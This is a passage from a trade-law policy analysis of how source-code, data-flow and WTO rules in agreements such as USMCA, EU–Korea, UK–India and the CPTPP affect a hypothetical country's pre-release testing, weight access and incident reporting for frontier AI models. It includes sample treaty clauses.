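B probably has the better argument. Tribunals try to give every word in a treaty some effect, and A's reading would give "specific" almost none. *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, reports the similar criticism that American agreements allow selected public bodies access case by case and leave no room for rules that apply in advance. Canada's official explanation of the treaty (Global Affairs Canada,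 *Canada Gazette, Part I, Volume 154, Number 34*, 2020) repeats the exception without explaining "specific".

The EU–Korea agreement avoids the problem. It lets authorities, including conformity assessment bodies, demand code "either prior to or following" import, sale or use. The agreement defines conformity assessment bodies as those that check whether a product meets legal requirements, and they can be government bodies or private ones using powers delegated by a government. A could therefore delegate these checks to a private laboratory.

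To get access under the EU–Korea article, an authority must still protect the code against unauthorised disclosure and be seeking compliance with a law that has a legitimate aim. Safe and trustworthy AI is one of the listed aims, so A's law should qualify. But an institute that wanted to read code only to learn more about AI could not rely on the exception. A's law should therefore set a standard that models have to meet, instead of only requiring developers to submit to a test.

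Kushe (2026), in *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, argues that the India–EU exceptions are "reactive by design" and give India no standing authority to test AI before it goes on the market. That reading is hard to reconcile with the agreement's text. Article 9.9 lets authorities require code for an inspection or examination "as a condition for" import, sale or use, and a condition of sale must be met before the sale. An inspection also doesn't require a suspected violation, as with routine restaurant inspections.

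Kushe prefers the UK–India article because a footnote mentions "algorithmic accountability". But the footnote covers only demands for code that further or follow an investigation, inspection or similar procedure, so it adds little to the exception. The exception itself is useful to A because it leaves out the word "specific". A routine inspection before release would probably fit, although the article, unlike the EU texts, doesn't say so explicitly.

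The CPTPP is the most restrictive agreement for a regulator that wants to read code, because it has no exception for regulatory access. It lets governments require changes to source code to make software comply with the law. The text mentions only modification, and Jones and colleagues read it that way in their brief, though the Software Freedom Law Center read it as covering disclosure too. To demand access to code, a CPTPP member would have to argue that the software was not mass-market, that it was used for critical infrastructure, or that the treaty's general exceptions applied.

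### Whether weights are source code or an algorithm

None of the five treaties defines source code. Jones and colleagues explain in their brief that a tribunal would therefore look for the term's ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Computer scientists told them that experts have no settled definition and often use "code" for machine learning models too. Jones and colleagues therefore think a tribunal might reasonably extend the article to algorithms, training data and other components.

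"Source code" could be read to include model weights, but that stretches the term a long way, since nobody writes weights as instructions. A tribunal that looked only at the words "source code" would probably conclude that weights are not source code.

USMCA and the UK–India agreement also protect certain algorithms, which gives B's developer a better argument. Both define an algorithm as a "defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". A toy lending model might multiply an applicant's income by 0.7 and their debts by 0.4, then subtract the second result from the first. The weights, 0.7 and 0.4, are not steps on their own, but "multiply income by 0.7" is a step, so code and weights together could count as an algorithm.

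However, the treaties protect only some algorithms. USMCA covers an algorithm "expressed in that source code", and the UK–India agreement covers one "embedded in the source code". If a programmer typed 0.7 directly into the lending program, the number would be part of the code, but a frontier model's weights are stored in separate files that the program loads when it runs. The weights are neither expressed nor embedded in the source code, so on a plain reading they fall outside both articles.

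B's best reply would be based on the article's purpose. USTR's *The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement Fact Sheet* presented the article as protection against forced disclosure of proprietary code and algorithms. A frontier developer's weights are worth more than most of its code, so it would be odd for the treaty to protect the code but not the weights. A tribunal might find this persuasive, though it would have to add weights to a text whose drafters did not include them in 2018.

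People who follow these treaties seem to regard what the source-code article covers as an open question. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* lists a side letter on source code and model weights as one possible result of the treaty's review. This is only speculation, but a side letter would be unnecessary if everyone agreed on the article's coverage.

Jones and colleagues warn in the brief that even a fairly narrow definition of source code might include application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which outside software sends requests to a model. That would make it difficult to test a model even by prompting it. An objection on these grounds seems unlikely to succeed where the evaluator only sends requests, because using an interface does not reveal the code behind it.

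The other is the system prompt, hidden instructions in ordinary language that a developer gives the model before a user types anything. The brief describes source code as instructions that a programmer supplies to a computer, and a system prompt fits that description better than weights do. Evaluators often need to see the system prompt because it can change how the model behaves, so A should mention system prompts by name if it has the chance to define source code.

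### Applying two treaties to the three duties

The table shows how A's demands on B's developer would probably fare under the wording of USMCA and the EU–Korea agreement. It covers only each agreement's source-code article.

| A's demand | USMCA wording | EU–Korea wording |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model with its filters off | Allowed (high confidence) | Allowed (high confidence) |
| Retraining the model and examining its internal activity, on the developer's machines | Probably allowed (moderate confidence) | Allowed (high confidence) |
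| Reading training code before every release | Probably a breach (low confidence) | Allowed with safeguards (high confidence) |
| Published framework and model report | Allowed (high confidence) | Allowed (high confidence) |
| Incident report | Allowed (high confidence) | Allowed (high confidence) |
| Reading code after a particular incident | Allowed with safeguards (high confidence) | Allowed with safeguards (high confidence) |

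An evaluator who tests a model by sending prompts and reading answers never sees the source code. The model's chain of thought is also output rather than source code. Switching off the filters requires the developer to change its software, but the USMCA article bans only demands for access to source code or its transfer. The EU–Korea article expressly preserves the right to require modifications.

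**Weights.** The verdict under USMCA depends on the argument that weights are neither source code nor an algorithm expressed in it. A's position could be stronger if the developer provides a tool for retraining the model and recording its internal activity, because the evaluator can then do the work without opening the program that runs the model. The draft already keeps this work on the developer's machines. It could also allow the developer to hide its source code from the evaluator, which would limit the test very little.

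If that argument failed, A would have to rely on the "specific" exception, and it might lose on that too. Under the EU–Korea agreement, it hardly matters whether weights are source code, because A could demand access before sale to enforce its safety law even if a tribunal decided they were.

**Training code.** Training code is source code on any definition, but A might still be able to demand it before every release under USMCA. The article bans a government from demanding a program's source code as a condition for the sale or use of "that software", or of products containing it. B's developer sells a model but keeps the program that trained it at home. A could argue that it has set no condition on the sale of the training program, because nobody is selling it.

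A tribunal might think this too clever, since A would still be making a foreign company disclose its code to enter the market, which the article was written to prevent. The gap also doesn't help with the code that runs the model, because customers use that code whenever they send a request. Nor would it help under the UK–India article, which covers every demand for source code, whatever A attaches it to.

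A rarely needs the training code itself. It can ask for records of what data the developer used or which tests the developer ran. A footnote in the UK–India agreement supports this approach by confirming that the agreement's source-code protection does not cover an algorithm written in another form, "including in prose". USMCA has no such footnote, but its reference to algorithms expressed in source code suggests the same limit. The main risk is that a tribunal accepts the broadest reading in the Oxford brief and treats training data as part of the code.

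Neither of the published documents, the safety framework and the model report, contains code. A developer could object if a regulator demanded a description detailed enough for another company to rebuild the algorithm. But the draft already lets developers withhold trade secrets from the public, and the regulator does not need code in the full version.

**Incident reports.** The notice contains no code either. The regulator may later want to read the code that failed. USMCA's exception works best here, because an incident at a particular company justifies a specific investigation under either A's reading or B's.

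Under USMCA, it also matters who does the testing. The exception lets a company's code go "to the regulatory body", and a public AI institute without regulatory powers may not be one. A can reduce this risk by having its regulator order the inspection and appoint the institute to carry it out. The institute's staff would then be working for the regulator, although a tribunal that reads the text strictly might still object.

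### Evidence that the article has changed a law

The best-known evidence concerns the EU's AI Act. In 2023, the news site Euractiv reported on documents obtained by Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, under the headline *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*. The brief by Jones and colleagues cites that article and says the EU had to scale back its plans for the Act to keep them consistent with its trade agreements. Irion co-wrote the brief, so the two sources are not independent.

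The Act's final wording restricts national authorities' access to the source code of high-risk systems, a category that includes software for hiring and credit scoring. Under Article 74, authorities can get the code only if they make a reasoned request and need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. They must also have exhausted other tests and checks of the developer's documents, or found them insufficient. The Commission's 2021 proposal lacked the last condition.

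The wording alone can't show why legislators added the condition. European companies also have trade secrets, and a legislature worried about leaks might have written the same condition without any treaty. Kushe even cites Article 74 as proof that the EU kept meaningful scrutiny for itself. Showing that trade law led legislators to add the condition would take evidence from inside the negotiations, so the reported documents matter more than a comparison of the texts.

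For general-purpose models, the Act does not set a stricter test for access to source code than for other forms of access. So even if trade commitments narrowed the rules for high-risk systems, the EU's powers over frontier models still cover source code.

The episode is still a useful warning for A, because a treaty can affect a law without any country bringing a case. A trade ministry may notice a possible conflict in a draft and ask for softer wording, normally without anyone outside the government seeing it happen. A's officials should expect the same objection from their own trade lawyers, and should have an answer ready for each level of access before those lawyers review the bill.

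New Zealand is another example, although there the article changed trade policy rather than domestic law. The Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the government, found that the CPTPP's source-code article did not adequately address Māori concerns about biased assumptions in algorithms and training data. New Zealand has since stopped negotiating such articles, Jones and colleagues report in their brief, and it left one out of its agreement with the UK. The United States withdrew its support for source-code articles in 2023.

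### The dispute over preventive audits

Critics say the article makes it hard for governments to inspect software before it causes harm. They include Irion, the Oxford group around Emily Jones, the European digital rights network EDRi and the American consumer group Public Citizen. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *CUSMA 2026 Reversing Big Tech's Power Grab* makes the same complaint about USMCA (CUSMA in Canada) and warns that the article could impede regulation of new AI technologies in all three member countries.

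The Oxford brief has the most developed version of the argument. Audits that rely on prompting alone are less rigorous, and a poor audit can be worse than none if it persuades the public to trust a dangerous system. Developers are reluctant to allow deeper access because they fear leaks and bad reviews. Jones and colleagues conclude that a government needs the legal power to require it, and that without access in advance, the government will often discover a breach only after someone has been hurt.

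They also doubt that the article protects companies much. Governments known for forced disclosure have not signed treaties that contain the article. A company normally can't invoke it directly and has to persuade its government to bring a case, whereas trade-secret law lets the company sue in a domestic court.

Industry groups answer that nobody has identified a reasonable law that the source-code article has stopped. In *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, counts the protection of code and algorithms among USMCA's most important digital commitments. People who write about the technology add that source code reveals little about how a trained model will behave, so a government loses little if it can't read it.

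The industry's challenge is fair because, apart from the AI Act, critics have mostly shown what the article could do rather than what it has done. But the evidence for its benefits is also thin. In 2015, the Software Freedom Law Center expected no country to make market access depend on the source code of ordinary commercial software. Because few governments were going to make such demands, it is difficult to show that the article has prevented any.

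The two sides disagree largely because they have different software in mind. If a program rejects loan applicants using rules a programmer wrote, people can understand it by reading its code, so a ban on routine access could hide unlawful discrimination. An evaluator learns far more about a frontier model from its weights and answers than from its code. The critics' argument is therefore stronger for older kinds of software, while A's main risk is that a tribunal extends the article to weights.

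Code still has some uses in a frontier model test. It can show whether the filters the developer described are running, or whether the program sends difficult requests to a different model from the one under test. An evaluator who suspected a developer of cheating would want to read it. A can reserve the power to inspect code for cases where it has grounds for suspicion, which even USMCA probably allows.

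Illinois will require audits from 2028, and these could provide the real example that industry asks for, because an auditor might need to see code. A private auditor is not a regulatory body, so USMCA's exception would not obviously apply if the developer were Canadian or Mexican. The developer would still have a weak case, because it chooses the auditor and may never have to show any code.

### Repairing the article

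The Oxford brief's preferred solution is to leave source-code articles out of future agreements. The WTO's intellectual property agreement already protects confidential information against unfair commercial use. Jones and colleagues would build on that protection with an article on trade secrets that bans only conduct "contrary to honest commercial practices" and expressly excludes regulation of AI.

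This would settle every doubtful verdict in the USMCA column if A and B were writing a new agreement. B's developer would then depend on B's government to negotiate a good trade-secrets article and on A's courts to enforce it. Companies are used to the source-code ban, so B would probably ask for something in return.

If the article stays, the brief suggests several changes to it. They would not all help A equally.

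| Proposed repair | Effect on the draft safety clauses |
|---|---|
| Define source code narrowly and exclude APIs | Protects testing by prompts; protects testing of weights if the definition excludes them too |
| Describe conformity assessment by its function, not by who does it | Lets private evaluators and foreign institutes do the testing |
| Confirm existing exceptions in copyright and trade-secret law | Little, since the draft doesn't rely on them |
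| Allow audits by researchers, workers and consumers | None, because the draft gives these groups no access |
| Allow disclosure in mediation and other disputes outside court | None |
| Exclude AI regulation from the agreement's restrictions | Covers all the duties, but also allows demands that A may dislike |

The narrow definition of source code is the most valuable fix for A, but excluding only APIs would leave the status of weights open. The definition should also explicitly exclude weights, training data, system prompts and test records. Developers would then lose the article's protection for these items. B could, for example, demand copies of the weights from A's companies, so the safety clauses would need their own limits on what an evaluator may do with them.

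The brief suggests describing conformity assessments as carried out "by or on behalf of" a regulator, which would cover two cases that the EU–Korea and UK–India wording does not clearly cover. Under the EU–Korea definition, a conformity assessment body belongs to one party and checks compliance with that party's laws. If B used A's institute, as the evaluation clause allows, the institute would be checking compliance with B's law, so it would not quite fit the definition. The UK–India article refers to a designated body "operating in a Party's territory", and an institute testing remotely from A may not be operating in B.

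The broadest fix is to copy an EU approach to privacy. The EU–New Zealand agreement lets each side adopt the data protection measures "it deems appropriate" and states that nothing in the agreement affects the protection those measures give. With similar wording for AI, negotiators would not have to update the exceptions whenever the technology changed. The brief also suggests a binding promise to respect each party's right to regulate the harms and risks of AI.

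This would give A nearly complete freedom, but B would have it too. If each government decides for itself what is appropriate, B could require A's developers to hand over their training code and weights, call this a safety measure, and pass the files to a local competitor. A therefore has good reason to want a narrower exception, tied to the tests that the agreement itself requires.

> *Illustration.* "Source code" means the human-readable text of a computer program. It does not include model weights, training data, system prompts, test records or an interface for sending requests to a model. The Article on source code does not prevent a Party from requiring access to source code, before or after release, for an evaluation under this Chapter by a regulator or a body acting on its behalf. The evaluator may examine source code and weights only on machines the developer controls, shall not copy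 either, and shall use what it learns only for the evaluation.

Under this clause, A could test a model by prompting it or examining its weights without relying on an exception, because neither would involve source code. The second half of the clause would let A read training code before release. The clause's last sentence gives B's developer more protection than USMCA does, since USMCA requires safeguards against unauthorised disclosure but has no rules on where the code must stay or whether the regulator may copy it.

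A should also adopt Kushe's recommendation to define a fixed version for audit and require companies to preserve code, logs and records of inputs and outputs. Developers update some systems continually, so a regulator that asks for "the code" months after an incident may get a different version from the one that failed. The clause on incidents could require developers to keep the code, logs and records for the version involved from the start of the 72-hour period. USMCA already lets a regulator order a company to preserve code for a specific investigation, but the order may arrive after the developer has deleted the version that failed.

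### Promises to other countries

A and B can change the source-code article only between themselves. Suppose A has an older agreement with Country C that copies USMCA. A developer from C could ask its government to object to a test that B has accepted, and nothing in the A–B agreement would reduce C's rights. If B has a similar agreement with C, it may break that agreement by passing the law A wants and applying it to every developer in its territory. Both governments need to check all their source-code articles before they sign, and the draft may have to follow the strictest one until they can renegotiate it.

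Members of a large agreement such as the CPTPP would have to agree on any amendment together. The *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) General Review Report* (2025), published by the UK government, presents the members' general review. It recommended negotiations on AI and on upgrading the rules for data flows, cybersecurity and consumer protection. Its list of topics did not include source code, though the list was not exhaustive. A CPTPP member that wants to test foreign models by examining their code would have to raise the subject itself.

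## Checking the draft against data-flow and data-location rules

A draft that complies with the source-code article can still break the promises to let companies send data abroad (the data-flow article) and keep their servers abroad (the data-location article). Safety inspectors tend to want evidence kept nearby, so their requirements can easily conflict with both articles.

It is also harder to argue that a rule falls outside these articles. Whether weights are source code is debatable, but they are plainly "information" or "data". Source-code articles protect only foreign-owned software, whereas the EU–Korea data-flow article covers transfers between the two sides regardless of who makes them, so B could object to a rule that A applies to its own developers.

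### The promises and their exceptions

USMCA has the broadest wording. Under Article 19.11 (International Trade Administration copy), no government may "prohibit or restrict the cross-border transfer of information" when the transfer is part of the business of a covered person, roughly an investor or service supplier from a member country. Under Article 19.12, no government may require such a person to "use or locate computing facilities" in its territory as a condition for doing business there. According to ICPA, the agreement's review had not changed either rule by 18 October 2026.

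The CPTPP contains similar promises, and the NUS Centre for International Law's *Selected provisions* (2023) reproduces the CPTPP's data-flow article. The EU's agreements instead ban only the kinds of restriction they list.

| | USMCA | CPTPP | EU–Korea | EU–Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned limits on data transfers | Any | Any | Six listed kinds | Five listed kinds |
| Measures the exception covers | Those "necessary" to achieve a legitimate public aim | Those meant "to achieve" such an aim | The same as CPTPP | The same as CPTPP |
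| How far a measure may go | No further than necessary | No further than "required" | No further than necessary | No further than necessary |
| Requirement to use local servers | Separate ban, with no exception in the article | Separate ban, with its own public-policy exception | On the list, under the same exception | On the list, under the same exception |

All four exceptions also rule out arbitrary discrimination and disguised restrictions on trade. DEPA's data-flow exception is identical to the CPTPP's, according to *The Digital Decide*.

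Under a footnote in USMCA, a measure also fails if it treats transfers differently "solely on the basis that they are cross-border" and this puts another member's service suppliers at a competitive disadvantage. It is unclear what the footnote adds to the other conditions, according to *More on Exceptions Language in Digital Trade Agreements* (2021), a trade-law blog post. A tribunal would probably still try to give the footnote some effect, which is a problem for any rule that applies only at the border.

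### Does USMCA's ban on local-server requirements have an exception?

The legal scholar Tiran Rahimian Bajgiran points out in the Canadian magazine Policy Options that Article 19.12 lacks the CPTPP's exception for legitimate public policy. Carey's *CPTPP e commerce consumer rights technology and data protection* confirms that the CPTPP lets governments require local servers for such an aim, subject to conditions.

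USMCA allows some exceptions to Article 19.12. Chapter 32 of the agreement, *Exceptions and General Provisions* (2023), applies three of the general exceptions in the WTO's services agreement, GATS, to the whole digital chapter. They cover measures necessary to protect public morals or public order, to protect life or health, and to enforce laws that are otherwise consistent with the agreement, including laws on safety. Rahimian Bajgiran acknowledges these exceptions but calls them narrow and says they don't, on their face, accommodate AI systems.

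That last criticism seems too strong. The exceptions list aims rather than technologies, so a rule meant to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon could qualify as protecting life. A rule against purely financial damage would be harder to fit under the exceptions. The country defending the rule would also have to show that it was necessary, a test that comes from WTO cases.

The second exception in Chapter 32 lets a government apply measures "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The words "it considers" leave much of the judgement to the government, which makes this the strongest exception available to A. But B would have the same discretion, and if a government calls every safety rule a matter of national security, its partners will soon do the same.

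### The two AI footnotes in the EU–Korea agreement

Article 5 of the European Union's agreement with Korea bans six ways of restricting transfers between the two sides. A government may not:

- require companies to process data on local facilities, or on facilities certified or approved locally
- require companies to store or process data locally
- prohibit storage or processing in the other side's territory
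- allow transfers only if the company uses local facilities or keeps data locally
- prohibit transfers into its own territory
- require its approval before data goes to the other side

The first AI footnote qualifies only the last item. It could matter if B's developer runs a chatbot on servers in B and A won't allow its launch until the model passes a test. Prompts from users in A can't reach those servers until A approves the launch, so B could call the test a requirement for approval before a data transfer. The footnote answers that objection by preserving the right to require certification or conformity assessment of AI before its sale or use.

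The wording covers services, so it includes a model that customers reach online, and "use" could include a developer's use of a model inside its own offices in A. But the test must serve cybersecurity or ensure compliance with laws that are consistent with the agreement. It must also comply with paragraph 3 of Article 5, which contains the general public-policy exception and its limits on discrimination and excessive restrictions.

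The reference to paragraph 3 takes away much of the footnote's value. A measure that meets paragraph 3 is lawful even if it breaches the list, so the footnote mostly gives A a clearer argument rather than a new right. It also doesn't help with the other five items. If A required a model both to pass a test and to run on servers certified in A, the footnote would support the test requirement, but the server requirement would still breach the first item on the list.

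The second AI footnote lists safe and trustworthy AI among the aims that can justify breaching any of the six bans, so A would not have to argue that AI safety is a legitimate aim. A would still have to show that its rule pursued that aim, because the footnote requires an "objective" interpretation. It would also have to show that no lighter restriction would achieve the aim, and this requirement would probably decide most disputes.

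Domínguez de Olazábal (2025), in *Digital Trade Agreements*, a paper for the digital rights network EDRi, argues that such exceptions offer little assurance in practice. The objection is fair in that a government relying on an exception starts from a breach and has to justify it. *The EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement* (2024), another trade-law blog post, raised the question of whether anyone would ever litigate these texts and suggested that their general statements of a "right to regulate" had little effect. There is little case law to settle the matter, so predictions about these texts, including those below, rest on their wording.

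Neither footnote would require B to regulate anything, so a negotiator would be wrong to report them as an AI safety commitment. Korea could repeal all its AI laws without breaching Article 5, because a government that imposes no restrictions has none to justify. The agreement's article on personal data requires governments to have a law and lets them go further, whereas the agreement allows them to regulate AI but does not require it.

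### The Singapore and Canada agreements

The European Union's agreement with Singapore has only the first five bans. It does not prohibit governments from requiring approval before a transfer, so it has no footnote on AI certification. Its footnote on legitimate aims is nearly identical to the Korean one.

The text that mentions AI less gives a regulator more freedom on this point. A government could require a licence for sending weights to Singapore without breaching the list's prohibitions, provided that the licence did not depend on using local servers or amount to a ban in practice. Under the Korean text, the government would need an exception to impose the same requirement.

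The Singapore agreement also forbids governments to require authorisation for a service solely because it is online, whereas the EU and Korea promise only to try to avoid this. A's testing duty should be allowed under both agreements because it applies on the basis of what a model might do. A footnote in the Singapore text also confirms that governments may require authorisation on other policy grounds.

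The EU–Canada text is still unpublished. Geist (2026), in *Canada’s First Digital Trade Agreement*, expects it to take months to appear and to resemble the EU's earlier agreements. The European Commission says only that the agreement will prevent "unjustified restrictions" on data flows. Until the text is published, nobody can tell whether Canada accepted the ban on prior approval or whether the text keeps either AI footnote.

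### Four requirements that A might impose

The table gives likely results for rules that A applies to a developer from B. The second column is for a treaty that copies USMCA and the third for one that copies the EU–Korea agreement.

| A's requirement | USMCA wording | EU–Korea wording |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on a government machine in A | Probably no breach (moderate confidence) | Probably no breach (moderate confidence) |
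| Testing on the developer's own machine, which must be in A | Probably a breach, and hard to excuse (moderate confidence) | Probably a breach, and hard to excuse (moderate confidence) |
| Keeping logs only in A | Breach, and hard to excuse (high confidence) | Breach, and hard to excuse (high confidence) |
| Ban on sending weights abroad | Breach, but the security exception may excuse it (moderate confidence) | Breach if it covers transfers to B; hard to excuse as a total ban (moderate confidence) |
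| Incident report with users' personal data | No breach (high confidence) | No breach, but privacy law may block the report (high confidence) |

### Testing on a secure machine

The result depends on whose machine it is. USMCA defines a computing facility as a server or storage device that handles information "for commercial use", and a public institute's test machine does not easily fit that description. USMCA's digital chapter and the EU–Korea agreement also exclude government-held information. That exclusion could have let B withhold incident notices, but it helps A here because it covers information processed on a government's behalf and, under a footnote in the Korean text, the computing facilities involved.

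A developer's own machine is different because the developer runs it as part of its business. If A required the machine to be in A, it would have to explain why inspectors could not travel to B or connect remotely, and for most tests it would have no good explanation.

Classified tests are the exception, because A would not want to type secret questions about biological weapons into a server in another country, where the developer's staff or B's government might record them. So A should let the developer choose where ordinary tests take place, and use a government machine only for classified ones. The draft lets evaluators examine weights only on machines the developer controls, so it would need a narrow exception, with a promise to delete the weights afterwards. B's developer may still refuse to send the weights, its most valuable file, to a foreign government, and A would then have to decide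 whether the classified tests were worth losing the model over.

### Logs for inspectors

After an incident, inspectors will want logs of what the model did. Requiring developers to store these logs in A is the simplest rule, but it is also the clearest breach of the four. USMCA prohibits local storage requirements, and the EU–Korea list explicitly bans data localisation. A could argue that logs kept for inspectors are not for "commercial use", but developers also need them to bill customers and fix faults.

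A rule that required a copy in A but allowed copies elsewhere would be easier to defend. It would not stop any data from leaving, so it might fall outside Article 5 of the EU–Korea agreement. Under USMCA, though, it would still require the developer to use storage in A.

A needs quick access to the logs, and their location matters only if access fails. The draft should therefore require developers to keep logs for a fixed period and produce them within, say, 24 hours, wherever the logs are stored. If a developer misses the deadline, the regulator could order it to keep a local copy from then on. USMCA's chapter on financial services similarly bans requirements for local servers as long as financial regulators have immediate and continuing access to the data.

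A should not demand a permanent live feed. Mexico has a similar rule for tax purposes, which since April 2026 has required platforms to give officials real-time access to their data. *Reinforce, Don't Reopen*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the rule's compatibility with USMCA's data-flow rules an open question. It also criticises the lack of published safeguards, independent oversight and clear limits on secondary use of the data. A request tied to a particular incident avoids most of these objections.

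### A ban on sending weights abroad

Country A might want to ban the transfer of dangerous models' weights abroad, so that they stay where its police can investigate a theft. Such a ban restricts data transfers by design. It would stop B's developer from training a model in a data centre in A and sending the weights home, or from placing copies on servers close to its customers outside A.

The USMCA footnote about cross-border transfers would be a problem for a rule that stops model weights from leaving a country. Suppose cloud companies in countries A and B compete to host a model. If weights can move freely within A but can't leave, A's company wins the contract regardless of its security. A could reply that it treats transfers abroad differently because foreign servers are harder to police, not "solely" because the transfers cross a border. That argument might work for a country with weak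 security, but it is unlikely to work for one whose data centres are as well protected as A's. A would probably have to rely on the essential security exception.

The EU–Korea article covers only transfers between the two sides, so A could ban transfers to Country D without breaching it. USMCA's wording has no such limit, and B might object if the ban hurt a company from B that wanted to use servers in D. For transfers to B, A's aim would qualify under the EU–Korea public-policy exception, but a total ban probably would not. The agreement also incorporates the security exception from the older EU–Korea trade agreement, and a drafter would have to check that exception separately.

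A better rule would require every facility that stores the weights, at home or abroad, to meet the same security standard. A should accept certificates issued in either country, since the EU–Korea list bans requirements to use facilities certified or approved locally. A could then forbid transfers to any facility that failed the standard, including one in A. If it still wanted to keep weights out of certain countries, it could name those countries and rely openly on the security exception.

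The drawback for A is that its police would have no power over a server in B, even a well-guarded one, and would need B's help to investigate there.

### Personal data in an incident report

If a model helps a user plan an attack, requiring the developer to report the conversation and the user's name does not breach a data-flow article. These articles stop governments from blocking data transfers, not from demanding them.

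B's privacy law may forbid the developer or B's regulator from sending the name to A, and the data-flow article would not reliably override that law. The EU–Korea agreement's privacy article would protect B's limits on transfers as long as B's law left some general way to transfer data. The Singapore version is broader and protects whatever privacy measures a government "deems appropriate" under its legal framework, on a similar condition. Both provisions begin "Nothing in this Agreement", so if the draft used similar wording, B could rely on it to withhold part of a report that the incident clause required it to send.

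In the first 72 hours, A needs to know what the model did, how, and whether other models could do the same. It rarely needs the user's name, so the standard report should leave out personal data or replace names with codes. This also removes B's best excuse for delay. If someone is in immediate danger, the police may need to identify the user, and B should make sure in advance that its privacy law allows this.

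> *Illustration.* A developer may keep covered models, logs and test machines in any country, at a facility that meets the security standard in Annex 3. Each Party shall accept a certificate of compliance issued in the other Party. A developer shall produce logs of an incident within 24 hours of a regulator's request. If the developer fails, the regulator may require it to keep a copy of later logs in the territory of the regulator's Party. A regulator may require a government machine only for tests that contain classified information, and shall delete the weights when those tests end. Incident reports shall not identify users, except where necessary to prevent imminent harm. Each Party shall ensure that its law permits that exception.

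A could add a sentence confirming that the safety duties serve a legitimate public policy objective under the data articles. Rahimian Bajgiran recommends a similar clarification for USMCA, which would not require rewriting the chapter. B should find this easy to accept, because A would still have to show that each rule was non-discriminatory and no stricter than necessary.

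## Checking the draft against WTO law

Countries A and B can change the clauses that bind only them, but not WTO law, which binds 166 governments. If A's safety law hurts a developer from Country C, C can bring a WTO case regardless of what A and B have agreed, and B could bring one too.

A WTO panel, usually three people, would ask what kind of trade the law affects, what A has promised about that trade, whether the law discriminates, and whether an exception applies. No government had brought a dispute about an AI measure when the WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025) was published, so predictions have to be based on earlier cases about gambling, asbestos, seals and tuna.

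### Is a model a good or a service?

The WTO's TBT Agreement governs technical regulations, standards and testing for goods, while GATS covers services. Members have debated since 1998 which rules apply to software delivered over the internet, and have never settled the question.

A model that customers reach online is probably a service, because a computer in another country processes the customer's request and sends back an answer. The WTO describes the development and implementation of AI as "at its core, a computer service". A model that a manufacturer builds into a toy or a car is part of a good, so a rule about how the model must behave is a rule about a product. The hardest case is a model whose weights a company publishes for download, because the customer gets a copy, as with a good, but the copy doesn't pass through customs.

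Some products combine a good and a service. A car's voice assistant, for example, may run partly on a chip in the dashboard and partly on a server abroad. In a 1997 case about bananas, the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals court, held that one measure can fall under both the goods rules and the services rules. Governments already raise complaints on both fronts. China has criticized an EU cybersecurity proposal under GATS for singling out "high-risk suppliers", according to Third World Network, and Freight News' *Members address current trade tensions, transparency at Goods Council meeting* (2026) lists the EU's proposed Cybersecurity Act among the new complaints in the WTO's council for goods. A should therefore make its law comply with both sets of rules, which differ considerably.

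| | Model reached online (GATS) | Model built into a product (TBT Agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| Treating foreign countries alike | Required | Required |
| Treating foreign and domestic suppliers alike | Only in sectors where A has promised it | Required |
| Showing that the rule is necessary | Mostly when A needs an exception | Required from the start |
| Telling other members | After adoption, if the rule significantly affects a sector A has opened | At the draft stage, with time for comments |
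| Using international standards | Little obligation | Required, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate |

Even for a model inside a product, the TBT Agreement would not cover all three duties. It covers rules about products and how companies make them, which would include a pre-release test. But a duty to publish a company-wide safety framework or to report an incident regulates the company, so a panel might well find that the agreement covers neither.

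### What A has promised about computer services

Under GATS, each member has a schedule that lists the service sectors it has opened to foreign suppliers and the limits it has kept. The WTO reports that 84 of the 141 schedules contain commitments on computer services and 53 cover the whole sector. A may have written its schedule in the 1990s, before anyone sold access to a chatbot, but that probably won't exempt chatbots from its commitments. In 2009 the Appellate Body applied China's commitment on distributing sound recordings to music sold over the internet, although China said it had only meant physical copies.

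A country that has opened a sector may not impose certain limits on it, such as a cap on the number of suppliers. In US–Gambling (2005), Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws against online betting. The United States had not meant to open its gambling market, but the Appellate Body read its commitment on "other recreational services" as including gambling, and treated a complete ban on online supply as a quota of zero.

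A's testing duty is different because it sets a condition that any developer can meet. A panel would probably treat it as domestic regulation, which GATS allows if the government administers it reasonably, objectively and impartially and decides on applications within a reasonable time. The draft's 30-day limit helps meet the timing requirement. But if A banned every model above some very high computation threshold and offered no test that a developer could pass, the ban would look much more like the American one.

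In addition, 72 governments have accepted more detailed rules on licensing and technical standards for services, in force since February 2024. These rules provide for governments to publish drafts and let interested people comment. If A is one of the 72, it should allow time for this in its timetable.

### A neutral threshold that catches mostly foreign firms

WTO law bans two kinds of discrimination. The most-favoured-nation rule stops country A from treating country C's suppliers worse than country B's, and the national treatment rule stops A from treating C's suppliers worse than its own. Both rules also cover laws that don't name a country. Otherwise, a government could single out a country's goods or suppliers by describing them. A German tariff of the early 1900s, for example, gave a lower rate to brown or dappled cows reared at least 300 metres above sea level, which in practice meant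 Swiss cows.

Computation and revenue thresholds could work in a similar way, whether or not anyone intends it. Only a handful of models are above 10^26 operations, so at most a handful of developers are above that line, though outsiders can't count them exactly. The best-known ones are American or Chinese.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 companies offer general-purpose models in A.

| Home country | Companies selling in A | With a model above 10^26 operations | Also above $500 million in revenue |
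|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Others | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If A imposes its fullest duties only on companies that pass both thresholds, those duties will apply to two-thirds of C's companies, a quarter of B's and none of A's. C's best evidence would be A's one frontier developer. Its model was trained with more than 10^26 operations and may be as dangerous as any of C's, but A exempts the company from the fullest duties because it earns only $300 million.

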